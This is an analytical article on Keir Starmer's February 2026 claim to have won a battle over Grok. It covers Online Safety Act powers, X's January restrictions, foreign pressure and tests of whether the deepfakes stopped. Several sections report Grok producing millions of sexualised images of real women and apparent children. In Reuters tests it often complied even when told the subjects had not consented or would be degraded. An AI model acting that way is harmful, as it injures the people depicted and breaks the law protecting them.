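# Keir Starmer's claim to have won against Grok, and his case for regulating all AI chatbots

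## What Starmer said and what it referred to

On 16 February 2026 Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said that his government had won a battle over Grok, an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot that people had used to make sexualised pictures of women and children. He added that the government had to do the same with all AI bots, and would. That day he visited St Mary's Church in Putney, south-west London, with the technology secretary, Liz Kendall. According to ChiswickW4's *Prime Minister Comes to Putney to Announce Online Safety Plans* (2026), he took questions from local schoolchildren and talked with parents. The visit was about children's safety online, and chatbots were one of the topics.

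Grok is a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, which has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. It answers typed requests with text or pictures, including altered photographs of real people. Grok is built into Musk's social network X, where its replies and images can appear publicly. xAI also provides a separate Grok website and app, called standalone Grok here. A change to Grok on X does not necessarily apply to standalone Grok, or vice versa.

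The pictures raised two legal problems. Making or sharing sexual or intimate images of a person without their consent is intimate image abuse, whether or not AI is used. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal in the UK whether it is photographed or AI-generated.

The main law on what online companies must do about such images is the Online Safety Act of 2023. Ofcom, a regulator independent of ministers, enforces it. The Act covers user-to-user services, on which one user can encounter what another has posted, made or shared, and search services, which search multiple websites or databases. Under the Act's illegal content duties, companies that run either kind must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it and remove it quickly. Certain services must also assess and reduce the risk of harm to children. X is a user-to-user service. A chatbot that only converses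 with one person at a time may be neither a user-to-user service nor a search service, and Starmer proposed to close this gap.

### The wording

The fullest report of the remark comes from the news agency AFP, in Daily Sabah's *UK targets AI chatbots in crackdown after Grok outcry* (2026). "We went into battle, we made the necessary steps, we threatened action," Starmer said, "and we won that battle in relation to Grok." He added, "we've got to do it with all AI bots". A version with "fought a battle" also circulates, but AFP has "went into battle". For the BBC, Kleinman, Goldsmith and Keenan, in *We will do battle with AI chatbots as we did with Grok*, quoted only a few of the words and paraphrased the rest, naming X as the defeated party. That is a fair reading, since a government can threaten a company but not a chatbot, but it also shows that the opponent in January was a large social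 network which the Online Safety Act already covered.

Several outlets, including AFP and DW in *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026), also credited Starmer with saying that the government would "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and force every chatbot provider to obey the illegal content duties. But those words come from the unattributed text of a UK government press release, *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"*, which officials published on 15 February for use the next day. Starmer himself gave a more general reason, saying that technology moves so quickly "that the legislation struggles to keep up", and so the government had to take "the necessary measures" for AI bots.

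### Other versions of the same claim

The victory claim was a month old by then. On 14 January, Starmer had told MPs only that he had been informed X was acting to comply with UK law, and that Ofcom's investigation would continue, according to AJ Bell's *X acting to comply with UK law, UK PM Starmer tells MPs*. After X announced restrictions on Grok, an unnamed source in the prime minister's office called them "a vindication for Keir Starmer", according to The Independent's *Grok deepfake restrictions a 'vindication' for Starmer* (2026). Some commentators agreed, including Eaton (2026), who wrote in *Starmer's war with Big Tech* on the day of the Putney visit that "it was Musk who blinked first", and complained that the government publicised its successes poorly.

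In its press release, the government described both its action and the result differently from Starmer's spoken remark. It said ministers had acted "to call out" the images, a milder description than threatening action, and that this "subsequently led to the function being removed". That result is a stronger and more precise claim than "we won", because it can be false. X's own January statement, quoted by The Independent, promised to "geoblock" the making of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing on X in places where such images are illegal. Geoblocking withholds a feature from users in particular countries, so under that promise the function would disappear in some places and remain in others. The statement's wording covered Grok on X, not standalone Grok.

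Starmer went further in a Substack post, *Giving children the space to grow*, which the BBC quoted the same day. He wrote that the government had acted fast to get X to repair Grok "so it could no longer make non-consensual images". He also drew a general lesson more openly than in his spoken remark, writing that the episode had made it clear that government intervention was needed to hold social media companies to account and keep young women safe. Two sentences later he extended this lesson from social media companies to chatbot providers, whom he wanted "firmly in scope" of the online safety laws. The only separate argument he gave for extending it was the pace of technological change.

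Kendall said in the press release that she had stood up to Grok and Musk "when they flouted British laws and British values". If X had broken existing laws, the Grok case is primarily an argument for enforcing them. Kendall also gave the broadest account of the new promise, telling Times Radio that the government would stop illegal content from AI chatbots "for anyone, adults too" (*Starmer pledges to act in 'months not years' to protect children*, The Independent, 2026). Nearly everything else in the day's announcement concerned children.

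Starmer returned to the subject of Grok twice in June. On 4 June he backed Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had just sued xAI over fake images of her, including one in a bikini, and said of the earlier dispute: "We won that." Sky News' *Starmer backs Labour MP Jess Asato suing Elon Musk's xAI over deepfakes* (2026) reported both remarks. They conflict less than they may seem to, because Asato says users made the images after she criticised Grok in January. Her claim therefore does not in itself show that Grok was still producing such pictures in June. It does show that, after the political win in January, at least one person who said Grok had harmed her was still seeking a remedy in the High Court.

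Four days later, at the industry conference London Tech Week, Starmer did not use the word "won". Most of his speech was about investment, including a commitment of around £400 million to buy specialist AI chips. Turning to safety and Grok, Starmer (2026) said in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* that the company had let people use its tools to create "disgusting, explicit AI images", and "So we took them on." He said all tech companies that fell short on keeping people safe could expect "the same decisiveness". He then asked companies to introduce controls on devices that would stop children sending or receiving sexually explicit images, and said the government would change the law if they chose not to. Pressing companies before legislating is one way of treating them as the government says it treated X, but for chatbots he had promised legislation straight away.

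### The chatbot promise among the day's other measures

The chatbot rule was a small part of the government's announcement on 16 February. The larger part was a new power over children's use of social media, which ministers put into the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. They planned to consult the public from March on measures such as a minimum age for social media and limits on infinite scrolling, and they wanted to be able to act on the answers within months, by a vote in the House of Commons, instead of waiting years for a new Act. The consultation was also to ask about limiting children's use of AI chatbots and of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location and so get round age checks. Restricting children's access to chatbots is a different policy from making chatbot companies deal with illegal content.

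Another measure, as Kleinman and colleagues described it, would give tech companies five days to preserve the data of a child who had died, where it might be relevant to the cause of death. Coroners would also notify Ofcom of the death of every child aged 5 to 18. Under the rules then in force, a coroner or the police had to request the data within 12 months of the death, and bereaved parents said companies had often deleted it by then. Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools died in 2022, believes he was attempting an online challenge, and she has never been able to get the data that might prove it.

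The public argument that followed was mostly about social media. Laura Trott, the Conservative education spokeswoman, called the consultation "inaction" and wanted under-16s off the platforms. Munira Wilson of the Liberal Democrats asked for a firmer timeline. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, did mention chatbots. He welcomed action against "high-risk" ones as part of a "downpayment" and asked for a new Online Safety Act. Nobody in the BBC's report argued against the chatbot rule or examined it.

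In the main text of the press release, the government promised to "force all AI chatbot providers" to abide by the illegal content duties. But in the notes for editors, it described an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would "allow the government to require" chatbots outside the Act to protect their users from illegal content. As described there, the amendment is an enabling power, which lets ministers make detailed rules later by regulations and puts no duty on any company until they do. *Tech platforms must wait for detail* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2026) noted the same evening that it was unclear how many of the day's changes the government would carry out, or when they would begin to affect companies.

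In mid-June Starmer announced a ban on under-16s using a range of social media apps, which the government expected to take effect in spring 2027, according to JURIST's *Starmer sets spring 2027 target for under-16 social media ban* (2026). A week later he said he would resign, as Law (2026) notes in *Is a Social Media Ban for Under 16s a Panacea for Online Child Safety?* By December Andy Burnham was prime minister, so the promise about chatbots had passed to a government that Starmer did not lead. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) is about Burnham's warnings about AI developing faster than humans can control it.

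### Five claims in one

Starmer's short remark contains at least five claims. Some could be true while others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The government threatened action. Public statements can settle this, but it matters who was in a position to do what. The heaviest penalties in view in January were a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's global revenue and, as a last resort, a ban in the UK, as New Statesman (2026) reported at the time. Both hung on an investigation by Ofcom. Ministers could back the regulator loudly and could propose new laws, but they could not impose the fine themselves.

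2. The threat made X change Grok. X did announce restrictions after the threats, and the order of events fits Starmer's account. It fits other accounts too. The backlash was international, and the European Commission was also examining whether Grok was spreading illegal content. To credit the British government one needs some sign that X responded to London in particular, in the timing of its changes or in where it applied them.

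3. The harm stopped. An announcement by X is evidence of what X intended. Whether people could still get such images out of Grok is a matter for tests and complaints, and the answer may differ between Grok on X and standalone Grok. "We won" could mean no more than that the company gave way. "It could no longer make non-consensual images" cannot.

4. The same can be done with other chatbots. X had a famous owner, a large British audience and a feature whose results appeared in public, where journalists and victims could see them. A chatbot that talks to one person in private may give the public nothing to be outraged by, and its provider may be a company few voters have heard of. It is also unclear what "it" stands for in "we've got to do it": threatening each company in turn, or binding all of them by law.

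5. A new rule is needed to do it. This is the claim that the rest of the remark supports least. If ministers got their way with X by threats and under existing law, their success is on its face an argument that existing law was enough. The case for a new rule has to come from somewhere else, namely from chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not reach, and from evidence that those chatbots produce illegal content which their providers would not otherwise prevent.

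## How the pressure on X worked in January 2026

In the last days of December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women with requests to Grok such as "put her in a bikini". Grok posted the altered pictures as public replies, where the women and their followers could see them. Some users asked for more extreme images. In *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, delivered on 12 January, Kendall (2026) described pictures of women tied up and gagged, with bruises or covered in blood. She also said that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, had reported criminal imagery of children as young as 11.

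The dispute moved quickly. Ofcom first contacted X about the pictures on 5 January, and X announced its main restrictions nine days later.

### Up to the paywall of 9 January

X's first official statement came on Saturday 3 January, after nearly a week of complaints. Its safety team said that X removed illegal content and suspended accounts, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. A news report, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, noted that the statement offered no apology for how Grok worked. X was treating Grok as a tool and the user as the only wrongdoer. This was at best a partial answer, because the Online Safety Act also puts duties on the service.

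Ofcom (2026) says it made urgent contact with X on Monday 5 January and gave the company until Friday 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in the UK. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, followed on 7 January. That law applies here because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. In its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (2026), the ICO said it had asked X and xAI what they were doing to comply.

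Starmer made his first threat on Thursday 8 January, three days after Ofcom set its deadline. He told Greatest Hits Radio that X had "got to get a grip" of Grok and that he had asked Ofcom for "all options to be on the table", as Black Country Radio's *'Get a grip' on Grok, Starmer tells X* reported. Only Ofcom could decide which of them to use.

On 9 January X replied to Ofcom by the deadline. The same day Grok began telling people who asked it for pictures on X that only paying subscribers could have them. The radio station LBC pointed out that X would hold the name and payment details of anyone making such a request. This fits X's first statement, since the restriction makes abusers easier to trace without stopping Grok from doing what they ask. The restriction applied only to requests addressed to Grok's account, so people who paid nothing could still alter photographs with X's own "Edit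 image" button or in standalone Grok.

Kendall called it an "insult" that Grok would still do this for anyone willing to pay. She made the threat of a ban explicit in *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (2026), published by her department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). She reminded xAI that the Online Safety Act includes a power to block services in the UK, and said Ofcom would have the government's "full support" if it chose to use that power. She also told Ofcom she expected news of its next steps in "days not weeks".

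### From the investigation to X's second retreat

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on Monday 12 January. It asked, among other things, whether X had taken appropriate steps against intimate image abuse and CSAM, removed illegal content quickly, and used effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. It also asked whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service. *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that officials later described this last question as the centre of the case. Withdrawing a feature does not make up for failing to assess its risks beforehand, so X could fix Grok completely and still have broken the Act.

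Kendall addressed the Commons the same day. She said that Ofcom's investigation "must not take months and months", and told X that it need not wait for Ofcom to finish. She set out the possible fine and court order, then turned to the government's own measures: a new criminal offence of creating intimate images without consent, and a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

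That evening Starmer told Labour MPs, "If X cannot control Grok, we will." He promised to do it fast, saying that a company that profits from harm and abuse loses "the right to self-regulate". This was his most forceful threat of the dispute, and in *Why Keir Starmer has gone to war with Elon Musk*, Eaton (2026) also explained why the government was happy to make it. Eaton cited polling in which 97 per cent of people thought AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children, and 96 per cent said the same about adults. Musk's net approval rating was minus 60, slightly worse than Starmer's minus 54.

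By Wednesday 14 January there were reports that X was giving way. At the weekly questions to the prime minister, the Labour MP Emily Darlington said that if the reports were correct, Musk had "climbed down today under pressure from this Government", though she did not know whether to trust X. Starmer replied that he had heard that morning that X was acting to comply, but he did not say from whom. He took no credit, and said that "X must act" and that the government would strengthen the law if necessary (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

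At 15:43 that day, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* that Grok on X had stopped responding to requests from both paying and non-paying users to undress real people. They understood the change to affect users in the UK and the EU.

X made its public announcement that night, UK time. It contained three restrictions, which Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) set out:

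- X had put technical measures in place so that Grok's account would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This applied to all users, including those who paid.
- Only paying subscribers could now create or edit any image through the Grok account.
- X would geoblock the generation of images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever that was illegal.

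The first and third restrictions are hard to reconcile. If X had stopped Grok from making such pictures for anyone, it had no need to block them country by country. The Record's *Elon Musk's X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* called the announcement confusing for this reason. X may have used "editing" to mean altering an existing photograph, which it restricted everywhere, and "generating" to mean making a new picture of a real person from a description, which it restricted only where the law forbids it. If so, a user in a country without such a law could still ask for a picture of a named woman in a bikini. X would also judge for itself where the pictures were illegal.

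Ofcom called the announcement "a welcome development" the next day and carried on with its investigation.

### Who held which lever

Starmer said "we threatened action", but ministers held few of the powers behind that threat, and none that could have forced X to change Grok that week.

| Measure | Who could use it | Position on 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on X | Ofcom, after an investigation | Investigation two days old |
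| Order to cut off X's payments or advertising | A court, if Ofcom applied | No application |
| Order to block X in the UK | A court, if Ofcom applied | No application |
| Offence of creating intimate images | Ministers, who chose the starting date | Announced, not yet in force |
| Ban on nudification tools | Parliament, on a proposal from ministers | Planned |
| Government departure from X | Ministers | "Under review" |

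The size of the possible fine depends on a company's revenue. Under Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the maximum is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue in its last full accounting period, whichever is greater. If R stands for that revenue,

maximum fine = the greater of £18 million and 0.1 × R.

The two amounts are equal when qualifying revenue is £180 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, so a company with qualifying revenue of £50 million could be fined £18 million, more than a third of its revenue. Above that, the percentage applies, so a company with £2 billion could be fined £200 million.

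The 10% applies only to "qualifying" revenue. SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) explains that Ofcom counts only worldwide revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services. Where Ofcom holds several companies in a group jointly liable, it applies the 10% to the whole group's qualifying revenue. Politicians and newspapers who spoke of 10% of X's global revenue were therefore simplifying, and possibly overstating the amount.

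The fine could also be far lower than the maximum. Ofcom must keep it proportionate to the failure. It must also take into account what the company has done to put the failure right, which gives a company under investigation a reason to act early. Before fining a company for breaking the Act's safety duties, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice of contravention, a formal statement that it has reasonable grounds to think the company broke the Act, and consider the company's reply. By January 2026 Ofcom had issued only six fines under the Act. It highlighted one of £1 million against a pornography company, the first of that size.

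A court order would have hurt X more. Ofcom can apply for two kinds under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A service restriction order (section 144) applies to businesses that support the site, such as payment providers and advertisers. An access restriction order (section 146) applies to businesses through which people reach the site, such as internet providers and app stores. People who spoke of a ban on X meant an access restriction order.

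To get a court order blocking a service, Ofcom has to show that cutting off payments or advertising has failed to prevent significant harm to people in the UK, or probably would fail. The court must then be satisfied that blocking is appropriate for preventing that harm and proportionate to the risk. It also has to consider the rights of the company, the businesses that would do the blocking, and UK users, of whom X had 19 million by Kendall's count. In some cases a court can act before Ofcom has issued a provisional notice, so a quick ban was legally possible. But Ofcom described such orders as a "significant regulatory intervention", and on 27 January its officials said that a ban was still possible but that the bar for going to court was high. X's restrictions had probably raised that bar further, because a court would now have to consider how much harm remained.

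Ministers kept some distance from that decision. Nick Anstead of the London School of Economics observed in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* (Nolan, 2026) that ministers had been going on television to say the matter was for Ofcom.

Of the ways to put pressure on X, ministers had the most control over the creation offence. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, and Parliament had voted in 2025 to make it a crime to create or request one without consent. But the new offence, in section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, could not take effect until ministers set a date, and by January 2026 they had not. The Ministry of Justice was asked why in a written question on 5 January. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, replied two weeks later that such provisions come into force by regulations to allow enough time to manage their effects,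 according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026).

By then the Grok dispute had made the government act faster. Kendall told MPs on 12 January that the offence would come into force that week, but *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which ministers signed on 15 January, set the date at 6 February. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister and justice secretary, said more accurately that it would become law "within weeks", according to LBC's *Legislation to ban non-consensual sexual images signed amid Grok AI backlash*.

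The offence covers fake intimate images of adults, made without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. It targets the people who type the requests, although Kendall also promised to make it a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, which would require services to take steps to prevent it. None of this was in force when X changed Grok. The offence may still have mattered, because X had limited its geoblock to places where the pictures were illegal, and from 6 February UK law was clearer that they were.

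The ban on nudification tools would have done less, because it probably would not have applied to Grok. Kendall announced it in response to Grok and proposed to put it in the Crime and Policing Bill, which would make it an offence to supply a tool designed to create such images. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned on 14 January that the ban might miss Grok because Grok has many other uses. According to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026), Kendall had written to her that the ban would apply only to apps whose sole purpose is to make fake nudes without consent.

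Ministers could also have stopped using X, as some MPs on all sides wanted. Kendall said the government would keep this under review. But she said more than a quarter of X's British users relied on it as their main source of news, and the government's views needed to reach them.

### The free-speech objection

Musk called the British government "fascist" and said it wanted "any excuse for censorship". He also argued that it was singling out his company, since other chatbots and digital tools can edit images the same way.

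The US government sided with Musk against a ban. On 11 January, Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, wrote that Britain was considering a "Russia-style X ban, to protect them from bikini images", according to Newswav's *US official warns UK against 'Russia-style' ban on X over AI-generated images* (2026). Two days later she told GB News that "nothing is off the table" if Starmer went ahead. The Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X* reported that the State Department was considering barring British officials from travelling to the United States. The threat was credible because in December the Trump administration had barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing technology companies to censor Americans.

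Not everyone in Washington backed Musk, however. Lammy said he had raised the pictures with Vice President JD Vance, a frequent critic of European online regulation, and that Vance agreed they were "entirely unacceptable". Vance's agreement is known only from Lammy's account.

The British government replied that the dispute was not about opinions. Kendall told MPs it was about violence against women and girls, and about enforcing Parliament's laws in Britain. Starmer posted on 15 January that "Free speech is not the freedom to violate consent", as quoted in Newswav's *PM calls on X to comply with UK laws immediately* (2026). Ofcom said it was "not a censor", because it judges whether companies have suitable systems and does not tell them which posts or accounts to remove. It added that the Act protects people in the UK and does not require companies to change what people in other countries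 see.

The government had much the stronger argument about the images themselves. Rogers's phrase "bikini images" left out the children and the women shown bound and bleeding, and few defenders of free speech claim a right to make sexual pictures of a real person against her will. The free-speech objection is stronger against the proposed remedy of blocking X, which would have cut millions of people off from lawful speech, including criticism of the government that was calling for tough action. Parliament evidently foresaw this problem, because it required a court to weigh users' rights before ordering a block. Ofcom's point about systems answers the charge of censoring particular posts, but not the objection to a block, which removes every post at once.

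Musk's complaint about being singled out is also partly fair. Darlington told the Commons that the abuse was "not just happening on X". But unlike most image tools, Grok on X published the result to a large audience, often directly beneath the victim's photograph.

### Britain's share of the credit

The Record described X's retreat as a rare change of policy in response to outside criticism, so the company must have been under heavy pressure. Britain was one of many governments applying it.

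Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed on Sunday. India said its complaint had led X to remove thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reported that the European Union was looking into possible breaches of its online safety rules, France had issued a warning, and Brazil had called for an investigation. On 13 January the US Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves. The next day California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI, and 28 campaign groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores.

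The order of events helps rule out some of these causes. Starmer told MPs around midday on 14 January that he already knew X was acting. That was about 4 a.m. in California, so Bonta had almost certainly not yet announced his investigation. The investigation may have influenced what X said publicly that night, but it is unlikely to have caused a decision that the British government already knew about. The same is probably true of the campaigners' letters.

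The dates of X's changes are equally consistent with the company giving way to Ofcom, to the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, or to the accumulated bad publicity. In favour of Britain's case, X put image requests behind a paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline and the day after Starmer's first threat, before any country had blocked Grok. It made its larger change two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Someone also told the prime minister before X told the public, which suggests that X cared what the British government thought. But the larger change also came within four days of the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, where X's owner could see how a ban worked in practice.

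According to early reports, the change affected both the UK and the EU, which suggests that X was responding to regulators who could impose large fines, including Ofcom. But X limited the editing of photographs worldwide, even though Ofcom had said expressly that X could comply with UK law without changing anything for users elsewhere. X may have found one rule easier to run than several. If not, some of the pressure must have come from outside Britain.

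Apple also put pressure on X, but this stayed secret until April. Three US senators wrote to Apple and Google on 9 January, according to *Wyden, Markey and Luján urge Apple and Google to remove X*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office. Apple replied on 30 January, and NBC News later obtained the reply. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (2026), Apple had found that both the X app and the Grok app breached its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then accepted that X had largely solved its problem, but rejected a revised version of the Grok app and warned that it could remove the app. It approved a later version.

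Apple's threat was in some ways stronger than anything Britain had. Apple could carry it out without an investigation or a court, and it could inspect each new version and keep refusing until it was satisfied. It also had leverage over standalone Grok, which Ofcom's investigation of X did not cover. The Next Web says Apple's letter explains X's shifting series of restrictions, but the evidence does not support this, because the published account gives no dates within January for Apple's demands. They could have come before X's announcement of 14 January, after it, or both. Apple was also under pressure itself, from the senators and campaigners.

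British pressure very probably contributed to X's decision, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive. Within the British effort, X had most reason to fear Ofcom, which had given it a deadline before Starmer said anything about Grok on the radio. Ministers made Ofcom's threat more prominent and more political, and may also have helped by making a ban seem more likely than it was. But Starmer's "we" has to include Ofcom, and he has to share the credit with governments that had gone further than his own, including Malaysia's. On 15 January, as British ministers were welcoming X's announcement, Malaysia's communications minister said his regulators had found the company's measures incomplete, and he kept the block on Grok in place.

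## Whether the images stopped and the law was enforced

Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January 2026, after X had added further safeguards. British ministers had welcomed X's promises the week before, and a month later Starmer called the outcome a victory. His claim can be judged by whether people could still make the images, if the aim was to protect women and children from them, or by whether a regulator found that X or xAI had broken British law, if the aim was to enforce it.

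### How many images Grok made before the restrictions

The two main estimates came out on 22 January. Both cover only pictures that Grok's account posted publicly on X.

In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, to count the images Grok posted. They found more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The surge began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

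The reporters used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether an image was sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women, and they meant this as a cautious estimate.

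The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation that studies online hate and disinformation, arrived at a higher number. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. It classed an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis put 12,995 of the sampled images in this class. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. The CCDH then scaled up:

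estimated total = (number in sample ÷ 20,000) × all images posted.

Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. That is one image of a child every 41 seconds, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

With a random sample of this size, sampling error barely affects the estimate of 3 million. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could matter more. If the analysis wrongly put one picture in a thousand into this category, 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. It could also have missed some that belonged there.

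In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, at the start of the surge. About 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. People who looked 18 or younger appeared in 2% of the images. This is four times the CCDH's share for children, but it includes images that were not sexualised.

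The figures of 41%, 53% and 65% do not seriously conflict, because the New York Times counted only women, the CCDH counted everyone and included swimwear, and AI Forensics looked at clothing over an earlier period. All three found that sexualised or scantily dressed people made up a very large part of what Grok was posting.

None of these figures is a count of crimes, however. As Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* pointed out, the CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so even Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would fit its definition. The estimates are also worldwide, with no separate figure for victims or users in the UK. Later writers have sometimes left out these qualifications. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, states that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images.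 The CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it covers sexualised images of people who looked like children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

Even the cautious estimate works out at 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Conger and colleagues compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Images are quicker to make than videos, but the forum had taken years to build its collection.

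### What people could still make afterwards

Neither the New York Times's count nor the CCDH's goes beyond the second week of January, so they cannot measure how far the number of images fell after X's main restrictions of 14 January. The evidence for that period comes from journalists and researchers who tried Grok or looked at what others had made with it.

Conger and colleagues reported that limiting image requests to paying users had already significantly cut the number of images Grok's public account produced. After 14 January, the account mostly stopped responding to requests to put women in bikinis, though it still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Reuters reporters also found that it was no longer producing "the same flood" of sexualised images. But CBS News reported on 26 January that verified users of X could still use Grok to undress people in photographs.

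The New York Times reported on 22 January that users could still make sexual images in private with standalone Grok, which X's restrictions did not cover. More than three weeks later, Starmer wrote that Grok "could no longer make non-consensual images".

Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK ran the most detailed test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, and told it that the people pictured had not consented.

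| Dates of test | Attempts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in mid-January, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person.

The lower share in late January may mean that xAI had tightened Grok's safeguards. But with so few attempts, a difference of this size would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything. The 24 failures also cannot all be attributed to safeguards, because Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave a generic error message, did not respond, or produced pictures of a different person.

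Reuters tried the same or nearly the same requests on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. None produced an image. Other companies had evidently managed to prevent this kind of abuse, so xAI could hardly argue that prevention was technically impossible. When Reuters asked xAI about the results, it repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

Reuters did not request full nudity or explicit sex, so its test does not show how Grok would have handled those requests. It did not break down the results by country, although at least one successful attempt came from a reporter based in London. It also did not say whether the reporters used standalone Grok or a private chat with Grok inside X, and Ofcom is investigating only the second. Both rounds of testing took place before Britain's new creation offence came into force on 6 February.

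Material made with the standalone Grok app could still reach X. Diciu reported for LBC that Guardian journalists used the app to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and could then post the videos on X. X had restricted one source of the material but was not reliably keeping the material off its site. The test does not show how often this would work.

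*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Euronews, 2026) reports that AI Forensics returned to Grok in mid-January and found that most of the user-generated content it analysed showed nudity or sexual activity. People could also still make sexualised images of individuals, it found. The first finding is weaker evidence against Starmer than it sounds, because xAI had introduced a "spicy" mode for adult content the previous summer, and sexual pictures of invented adults differ from pictures of real women who have not agreed to them.

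By 19 March xAI had limited image generation in standalone Grok to paying subscribers, as X had done with Grok's account in January. But in June Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that Wired found dozens of images and videos, some stylised and others resembling real photographs, and that the women included the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. After Wired asked about them, some of the material became unavailable, and X removed some posts for breaking its rules.

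Wired's investigation gives no success rate to compare with Reuters's, so it cannot show whether Grok had become safer since January. Wired found dozens of examples, compared with millions in early January, but it was not trying to count them all. InternetUA reports that in the same month Canada's privacy commissioner, who had been investigating xAI, faulted the company for not building in proper safeguards from the start and had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

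In November, Oregon and Virginia sued xAI's owner, SpaceX, over Grok's sexual images of women and girls. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and of failing to stop the images spreading on X. Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in the images. Harrison Dupré (2026) observed in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the company replied with a long, serious statement about protecting children, very different in tone from its earlier answers to the press. The lawsuits mostly concern the surge around New Year, and the states have yet to prove their claims.

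### Ofcom's own test of X and Grok

Ofcom announced its own test of X and Grok on 17 February, the day after Starmer declared victory. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists it as a "behavioural audit". Investigators in such an audit use a service as an ordinary person would and record what happens, instead of relying on the company's account of its systems.

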